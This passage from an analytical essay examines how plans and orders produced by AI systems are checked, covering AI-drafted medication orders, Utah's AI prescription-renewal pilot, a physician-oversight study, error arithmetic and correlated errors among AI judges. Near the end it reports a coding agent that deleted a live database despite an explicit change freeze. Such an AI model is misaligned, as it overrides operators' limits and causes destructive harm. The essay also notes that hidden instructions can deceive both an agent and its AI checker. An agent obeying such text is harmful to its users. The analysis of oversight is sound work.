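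Even a tool's record can be wrong about the outcome. Scanning a bar code on a doorframe produces a valid entry but does not show who received the drug. An airline's system might return "success" when it has only received the request. Mittal and colleagues recommend giving users evidence from the system itself, such as screenshots or short replays. One participant in their survey no longer relies on the agent's account and reviews the changed lines of code before accepting them. After the cancellation, the software could look up both of the traveller's bookings again and show him their current status beside the plan he approved.

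## What happens when an AI system writes the medication order?

In the hospital studies, a person chose the drug, dose and frequency, even if a menu or a default influenced the choice. AI systems now write some medication orders. Some systems draft orders from what a doctor says during a visit, and the doctor signs them afterwards. In Utah, an AI system can renew certain prescriptions, and the state may eventually let it do this without a doctor approving first.

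### Drafting an order from a conversation

*Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises Oracle's account of a tool that listens to a visit and drafts orders for drugs, tests and referrals. The tool also draws on the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's favourite orders and the organisation's preferences. A physician reviews and approves each draft. Abridge's *Product Pulse* describes a similar tool that matches its drafts to the organisation's preference lists. The drafts appear in the patient's record after the visit.

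In order entry, the doctor turns her own intention into an order. The model does most of this work when these tools are used, so many capture errors would now start with the model. It first has to recognise whether the doctor wants to order something, because she might mention a drug only to explain why she is avoiding it. It then has to complete the order, which is difficult because people seldom say every field aloud. A doctor might say "let's start you on methotrexate for the arthritis" without giving a dose or frequency.

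The model could leave those fields blank, or infer them from her favourites or the patient's earlier orders. Neither company explains what its tool does with a dose that nobody mentioned, and neither account gives an error rate. An inferred dose carries the same risk as a default, such as the one that raised a patient's baclofen by half. It may also be harder to correct, because it could differ from one visit to the next, while a default is the same for every doctor and a hospital can find and change it. A draft that marked inferred values would at least show the doctor which ones to check.

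The conversation can also supply facts that orders often lack. If the doctor tells her patient to take the tablets once a week for arthritis, the model could record the frequency and the reason so that the pharmacist can see them. But neither company describes passing any of the conversation to the pharmacist.

When an AI system writes the order, the doctor becomes the first person to check it, and people easily accept a plausible draft. Oracle says its agent has saved physicians more than 200,000 hours since its launch, but that figure does not measure how closely they read the drafts.

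### How the Utah pilot renews a prescription

In January 2026, Utah and the company Doctronic launched what Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls the first state-approved programme of its kind. The terms are in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A renewal works as follows:

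1. The patient proves her identity and sends a photo of the bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs, laboratory tests and changes in her health.
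4. The AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician.

The AI may not start a drug or change a dose, so it never has to infer either. The main danger is that it correctly copies an order that no longer suits the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned in an April letter that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board learned of the pilot only after it began, and asked the state to suspend it.

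The state refused, but it examined what information the AI lacks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the Surescripts record, which mainly shows what pharmacies have dispensed, with a full health record. The full record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and past reactions to drugs. It may show that a doctor recently stopped the drug even though the prescription still looks active. CancelRx messages are meant to close this gap. The patient's own doctor may not notice the mistake either. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Doctronic updates Surescripts but does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal.

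The office considered requiring access to the full record but recommended only encouraging it, so that patients without a regular doctor could still use the service. It noted that telehealth doctors often renew prescriptions without a full record, and that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own file. It also conceded that a pharmacist or emergency doctor can talk to or examine the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term disease, which the pilot covers.

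The drug list provides some protection. It had 192 entries when the parties signed, including blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics, and methotrexate is not on it. According to the memo, the list also excludes drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memo proposes requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list: three that prevent blood clots and one diuretic. It also recommends removing flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that the state later removed one drug but does not name the drug.

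### Three phases of review

The agreement reduces the physicians' role in stages.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, plus a quarterly analysis of cases passed to physicians | Afterwards |

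The 250 patients are the total for the whole pilot, not for each class of drug. That is little more than one patient per drug on the list, although some patients renew several. Physicians may therefore see few or no renewals of a less common drug before phase 2 begins. Even if none of the 250 patients was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence limit.

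A physician can catch an error before the order reaches the pharmacy only in phase 1. From phase 2 on, the pharmacist is the last professional to see most renewals before the patient gets the drug. The prescription must carry a label showing that an AI system renewed it, and the pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic physician. But a pharmacist who has only dispensing records lacks much of the same information that the AI lacks.

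Sampling in phase 3 can reveal a repeated fault but will miss most single errors. If physicians review a random share *f* of renewals and the same fault affects *k* of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

> P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The chance that a physician reviews at least one affected renewal is 5% to 10% if the fault affects a single renewal, and 64% to 88% if it affects 20. The physician still has to recognise the fault.

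The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the pilot will move to phase 2 only after it has shown consistent safety. The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. The plan for phase 2 may also have changed. The agreement requires the company to check every case in that phase, though the state can approve changes in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10%. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1.

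### The first five months

In May, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and with 69% of the referrals. The next table converts these percentages into cases per 100 requests.

| | Physician agreed with the AI | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
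| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 19 | 9 |

In the nine cases at the bottom right, the physician thought the AI had been too cautious, which takes extra time but is unlikely to injure anyone directly. The six cases above them matter more for safety. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* explains that the physician wanted more information in these cases, such as laboratory results to confirm that renewal was appropriate. In phase 2, prescriptions like these would reach the pharmacy before a physician could ask for that information.

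A second physician reviewed these six and usually thought the first had not needed to ask. Agreement rises from 91% to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. But this method can only raise the figure, because second physicians apparently did not review the renewals that the first had approved, and they might have objected to some. The Mayo Clinic study of auto-verification had the same weakness.

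The state's slides report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, but give no figures. The reviewers worked for Doctronic. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small.

In March, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the pilot for having no plans for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which is to include outside validation of the company's data.

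The evidence on injuries is also limited. About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company's analyses rated the risk in disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Physicians were still approving every renewal, so this record reflects the AI and the physicians together. The record would also miss any injury that no one noticed or connected to the renewal. An outside team that deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The state also had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

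### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah widened AI's role by approving three more pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, further renewals, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health will provide the acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The pilots could eventually provide drugs and care plans without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

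A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because there is no earlier order to compare it with, and the AI has to diagnose the patient as well as choose a drug. A checker therefore needs to know whether the AI asked the right questions.

### Taking the history but leaving the advice to a doctor

Google researchers tested g-AMIE, a system that separates these tasks (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). g-AMIE interviews a patient by text but may not give individual medical advice. A second program screens each reply and rewrites any that contains advice. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a structured note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A doctor reads these beside the full transcript, can edit them, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

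The researchers chose the medical conditions for 60 scenarios, and a laboratory that runs clinical examinations wrote them for actors playing patients. Each scenario went to g-AMIE and to two groups of clinicians working under the same restriction. One group had 20 primary care doctors early in their careers, and the other had 10 nurse practitioners and 10 physician assistants. Twenty doctors with more experience oversaw the cases without knowing whether a person or g-AMIE had done the interview. Independent doctors then rated the results.

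| | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overseeing doctor approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |

g-AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs in each scenario, covering 64% of them, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. It still missed more than a third, and an overseeing doctor can't read the answer to a question that nobody asked.

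Reviewing g-AMIE's work took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians', probably because its notes were wordier. The review took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but the saving is approximate because the comparison is across studies.

The overseeing doctors' review helped less than their high approval rate might suggest. Their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 22%. Similarly, people who edited an agent's good plans often made them worse. The independent doctors considered the overseeing doctor's decision appropriate in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Since the overseeing doctors approved 56 of the 60 messages, they must have approved at least 26 in cases where the independent doctors faulted the decision. The independent doctors' usual complaint was that the overseeing doctor had not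 edited the notes properly.

The comparison probably underestimates clinicians, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. Doctors don't normally interview patients by text while withholding all advice, and the clinicians in the study had little chance to get used to it. The patients were actors, and the study did not measure errors in drug doses. The results therefore support the idea that having a doctor authorise an AI's advice is workable, but don't show how many dangerous prescriptions the doctor would stop.

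### Agreement with and without seeing the answer

The physicians in Utah reviewed a decision that the AI had already made. The doctors who oversaw g-AMIE did not know who had written the draft, so they could not favour or distrust it for coming from an AI. But they did see the proposed diagnosis and plan, which can influence a reviewer no matter who wrote them.

Suppose a physician working alone would reach the AI's answer in a share *b* of cases. In a share *s* of the remaining cases, she goes along with the AI once she has seen its answer. If seeing the answer never turns her against it, the agreement that researchers observe is:

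> A = b + (1 − b) × s

If the physician would have reached the AI's answer on her own in 91% of cases and the AI never sways her, *A* is 91%. If she would have reached it in only 70% of cases but goes along with the AI in 70% of the others, *A* is also 91%. In the second case, she and the AI would have disagreed on 30% of patients, but the measured disagreement would be only 9%. Blind agreement, reached before the physician sees the AI's answer, measures *b* directly, so it is stronger evidence that the AI's judgement matches hers.

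For the same reason, a physician's disagreement means more when she has seen the answer, because she objected despite the suggestion. The true rate of disagreement in Utah may therefore be higher than 9%. It could also be lower, if physicians were stricter than usual because they knew an AI had made the decision.

The state could find out by hiding the AI's recommendation in a random sample of cases and asking physicians to decide from the same interview and pharmacy record. Even then, the physician would depend on what the AI had asked and what the patient had answered. Alan Smith, the board's chair, raised this problem in May, according to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026). If a patient leaves out part of her history, the AI's conclusion can be wrong, and a physician who reads the same interview may agree with it. For some patients, a physician would have to interview the patient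 separately and consult the full health record.

A physician who reviews a case without seeing the AI's decision can still make the same mistake as the AI, such as overlooking an interaction between two drugs. To measure how many dangerous renewals physicians stop, the state would have to plant known errors among the cases they review, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Staff would need to remove the planted cases before any prescription reached a pharmacy.

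## When does a checked plan reduce total harm?

A checking step can stop many errors and still leave people worse off. Simple arithmetic shows when this happens and why a second checker may help less than expected.

### Counting errors with and without the step

Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks without recording a plan. If *m* harmful errors come from the person's instruction or the agent's choice of what to do, and another *x* arise in execution, the total is *m* + *x*.

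Now suppose the agents record their plans and someone checks them. The check removes a share *s* of the *m* errors. Recording the plans also introduces *n* new capture errors, and the check catches a share *t* of these. The total becomes:

> m(1 − s) + n(1 − t) + x

Execution errors stay the same, because a check before the agent acts can't stop it from departing from the plan later. The step therefore reduces the total only if the old errors it removes outnumber the new ones it lets through:

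> m × s > n × (1 − t)

The table works through two invented cases, each with 1,000 tasks.

| | Good check | Poor check |
|---|---|---|
| Original errors (m) | 40 | 40 |
| Share of these removed (s) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| New capture errors (n) | 10 | 20 |
| Share of these caught (t) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Original errors that remain | 20 | 32 |
| New errors that remain | 5 | 16 |
| Execution errors (x) | 30 | 30 |
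| **Total with the step** | **55** | **78** |
| **Total without it** | **70** | **70** |

The poor check still catches 8 original errors and 4 new ones. A company that counted only caught errors would record 12 successes, even though the total had risen by 8.

Nobody has measured all of these quantities for agents. If the people checking plans in the first case caught only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused planted dangerous commands, they would remove about 5 of the 40 original errors and miss about 9 of the 10 new ones. The total would rise from 70 to 73. People may well do better with plans than with single commands, since users reject plans far more often.

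In practice, *x* can change too. A runtime monitor that compares each call with the plan, as Soteria's does in strict mode, can lower *x*, but *x* could rise if people watch the agent less closely after approving its plan.

### Severity, delay and rejected plans

The errors a check adds may be more or less severe than those it removes. The good check removes 20 errors and adds 5, so if the added errors do more than four times as much harm on average as the removed ones, total harm rises even though there are fewer errors. This is a concern for hospitals because order entry mostly reduced errors that seldom injured anyone.

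Checking also costs time, and checkers reject or spoil some good plans. Let *h₁* be the average harm from an original error and *h₂* the average harm from a new one. *D* is the cost of writing, checking and waiting for all 1,000 plans, and *R* is the cost of good plans that the checker rejects or makes worse. The step is worthwhile if:

> h₁ms − h₂n(1 − t) > D + R

If every error costs $100, the good check saves $1,500. Paying a person $20 an hour to spend three minutes on each plan would use up $1,000 of that. Wrongly rejecting 100 plans, at a cost of $5 each, would use up the other $500. If an average error cost $1,000, the same check would be well worth making.

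*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a similar model for reviewing single actions. If reviewing an action costs *c* and an unreviewed action causes an expected harm *h*, people should review every action when *h* exceeds *c* and none when it doesn't. The answer changes if errors spread, because an agent may build on an earlier mistake that nobody caught. It can then be best to leave only a share *a* of actions unreviewed:

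> a = (c − h) / (2βh)

β measures how strongly errors spread. In the book's example, which uses illustrative numbers, harm per action is a third of the cost of review, and a person should review about a fifth of the actions.

The model appears to assume that review removes all the expected harm, *h*. If reviewers catch only a share *d* of it, and errors don't spread, review is worthwhile only when *d* × *h* exceeds the cost of the review, *c*. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, *h* would have to be more than seven times *c*.

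### Two checkers who miss the same errors

A second checker seems an obvious way to raise *s*. If two checkers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, they both miss only 9%. But some errors are hard for everyone. If each checker misses a share *q* and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is:

> q² + r × q × (1 − q)

If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 19.5% of errors. The second checker then catches only 35% of the errors the first missed, compared with 70% if their misses were independent.

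The same reasoning applies to an agent and its checker. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes measuring how far they share blind spots by dividing the checker's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors planted from another source. A ratio of 1 means they fail independently. A higher ratio means the checker misses a larger share of the agent's errors than of the planted ones, so a test with planted errors would overestimate *s*.

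A model can miss many of its own errors when it checks its work. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test in which 14 open models missed 64.5% of their own errors but caught the same errors when researchers presented them as someone else's.

### What hospitals learned from double-checking

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before one of them gives the dose. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation, supports this for a few high-risk tasks. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* lists studies in which the second person caught as many as 95% of errors, but the results vary widely. In one simulation, a second nurse with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity.

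According to ISMP, a second person working separately will probably catch a random slip, such as a miscalculated dose, but is less likely to catch a mistake caused by a confusing label, because both people read the same label.

Evidence from real wards is weaker. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses followed the policy. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

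In *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026), Johanna Westbrook, who also led the Australian trial of order entry, argues for ending mandatory double-checks. Her team observed more than 5,100 doses at a children's hospital. The policy required nurses to check independently, but they did so in only 1% of checks and shared information in 93%. Double-checking was not associated with fewer or less severe errors, but nurses made fewer errors when they chose to double-check drugs that did not require it.

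Westbrook's team also ran a simulation in which nurses looked for planted errors. Independent pairs caught 77.7% of the errors and single nurses caught 66.3%, though only experienced nurses clearly benefited from the second check. Westbrook emphasises that each nurse caught fewer errors in a pair than alone, which she attributes to people making less effort when they share a task.

Single nurses missed about 34% of errors, so by the arithmetic above, two fully independent checks should have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, which a correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses would produce, though reduced effort may explain part of the difference.

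A second check can take a lot of nursing time even when it prevents errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without. Westbrook puts the time for a second check at 6 to 9 minutes. Together, these figures imply roughly 115 to 175 hours of nursing time for each error prevented. That much time might be justified for a drug that can kill, but it is hard to justify for a mild painkiller.

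### Shared errors among language models

Running several AI checkers costs much less than employing several nurses, but models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

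Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in more recent models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model.

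A formula converts *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

> k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The best single model matched or beat the panel on every dataset.

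Panels can still help a little. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones, but the panel outperformed each of its members. Less similar models share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open ones. But a panel of six leading models and five smaller ones voted correctly 91.5% of the time, below the 93.3% of the three leading models. On a second dataset, the mixed panel did best. All these studies had models judge text or label data, so a developer would have to test a combination on the kind of plans it will check.

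Ordinary code is a more independent checker than a language model. A program that compares two booking numbers doesn't have a language model's weaknesses, but it checks only the rules someone wrote. Neither checker can supply a fact missing from the request, such as which booking the traveller wants to keep.

### How far the hospital comparison holds

Hospitals prescribe from a limited list of drugs with known doses, yet the hospital in Chengdu needed about 90,000 rules. A general-purpose agent may receive almost any request, so often no template or rule will fit, which weakens the case for checking its plans. An agent that only handles airline bookings is more like a hospital pharmacy, and Soteria covered three sets of tasks with 98 rules.

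A pharmacist has a licence and years of training, but an agent's user may not understand the plan at all. The user studies suggest that this weakens the check considerably. The user's one advantage over a pharmacist is knowing what he meant, which can help him catch capture errors.

Plans are harder for people to review when agents produce many of them quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as impossible for people to approve each action as agents take on longer and more complex tasks. Software handles volume and speed better because it can check a plan in seconds and doesn't get tired. If people must be involved, a recorded plan at least lets them make one decision about many actions.

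The risk of hostile text makes the case for recording and checking an agent's plan stronger than the hospital evidence would suggest. People sometimes forge prescriptions, but pharmacists do not normally have to worry that a laboratory report contains hidden instructions to them. Agents do face such instructions, and a plan fixed beforehand prevents the instructions from adding steps. The protection is weaker if the checker is a language model that reads the same text. Ghanem points out that attacks designed for one model often work on similar ones, so text that deceives the agent may also deceive its checker.

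Nobody can take back a drug once the patient has absorbed it, but users can often undo an agent's actions. This weakens the case for checking reversible actions in advance, but the case for checking irreversible ones remains strong. Ghanem describes a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite an explicit freeze on changes. The company recovered the data from a backup.

People can easily overestimate what an agent can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) distinguishes exact restoration from compensation, difficult recovery and irreversible effects. It argues that an "undo" command is not enough to justify letting an agent act alone. The system must have saved the earlier state, and it must have permission to restore it and a tested way to do so without destroying later work. The action must also have had no irreversible effects elsewhere. If the agent cancels the wrong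 flight, a refund would compensate the traveller, but he could still lose his seat.

Accountability is also weaker for agents. Doctors, pharmacists and nurses answer to employers and licensing bodies for what they sign. A user who clicks "approve" may take the blame without having had the time or knowledge to judge the plan. Ghanem proposes instead that a named person be responsible for the agent's rules and limits and have the power to stop it. A recorded plan helps show afterwards who authorised what, which is useful in a dispute but doesn't prevent the error.

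### The case against checking plans

Even if a plan check catches some errors, other measures may prevent more harm with less effort. In Soteria's tests, the runtime monitor made a much larger difference than verifying the plan. Anthropic's automatic checker stopped far more planted commands than people did. Restricted permissions and backups limit damage without any review. A fair test therefore compares an agent that already has these protections with the same agent plus a plan check. In the model above, *m* would then include only the errors that the other protections miss.

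A check that reduces total errors now could increase them as models improve. The good check lets through 5 new errors and removes half of the original ones, so it reduces the total only if there are more than 10 original errors. If a better agent cut *m* from 40 to 8 and nothing else changed, the check would remove 4 errors and add 5. A better model would probably also write better plans, which would lower *n*, but users could still misread a good plan and change it for the worse.

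Checking also reduces the benefit of using an agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that the burden of oversight can undermine the value of an agent that works on its own. Anthropic reports that business customers who replaced manual approval with its automatic checker submitted about 25% more code changes, although the customers who switched may have differed in other ways. A mandatory check can also do harm if everyone assumes someone else will find the mistake, as ISMP warns about double-checks in hospitals.

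This argument against having people check plans is convincing for routine, reversible work, but weaker when nobody can undo the action and only the user knows a fact the agent needs. For a single cancellation, asking the user one question at the right point would probably supply that fact without a full recorded plan. A full plan is more useful when the steps depend on one another, for example when the agent must secure a new flight before it cancels the old one.

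### Which tasks need a full check?

Based on the model, it seems best to reserve a full check for tasks where an error would do serious harm and the checker has a good chance of noticing it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes sorting actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. In this framework, software always blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. Ghanem adds three considerations: how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the agent.

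The table applies these ideas to some everyday tasks.

| Task | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for flights, or drafting an email that the user will send | None beyond limited permissions | An error costs little, and the user sees the result before anything happens |
| Editing files with a tested backup, or buying routine supplies within a signed limit | Light: rules and a runtime monitor, with a person reviewing a sample afterwards | The backup or limit caps the harm, and reviewing every plan would cost too much |
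| Cancelling a ticket, paying a new recipient, or deleting the only copy of a file | Full: a recorded plan, software checks, and approval by someone who knows the relevant facts | The harm may be permanent, and the rules may allow the wrong choice |

A task should get a stricter check if the agent reads text from strangers and can also send messages or money. If an action is too urgent for a proper review, a rushed approval adds little protection. It is better to set limits in advance or block the action entirely.

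Hospitals already choose which drugs to double-check in a similar way. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of hospitals required a double-check for injected chemotherapy and 75% for oral chemotherapy. Asked which other drugs needed one, only 2 of the 64 hospitals that answered named oral methotrexate, perhaps because a weekly arthritis tablet doesn't look like a high-risk drug.

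*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian units, is weak evidence for checking everything. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units with no double-checks did not report significantly more errors than those that checked all drugs, so it is doubtful that less checking explains the difference. Units may also have introduced selective checks because they had already noticed more errors.

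Sorting can fail if the software assesses a task's risk too early. The traveller's request may look like a routine change until the agent finds that he can't get the seat back. The software should therefore assess the risk again just before each action, using what the agent has learned since it wrote the plan.
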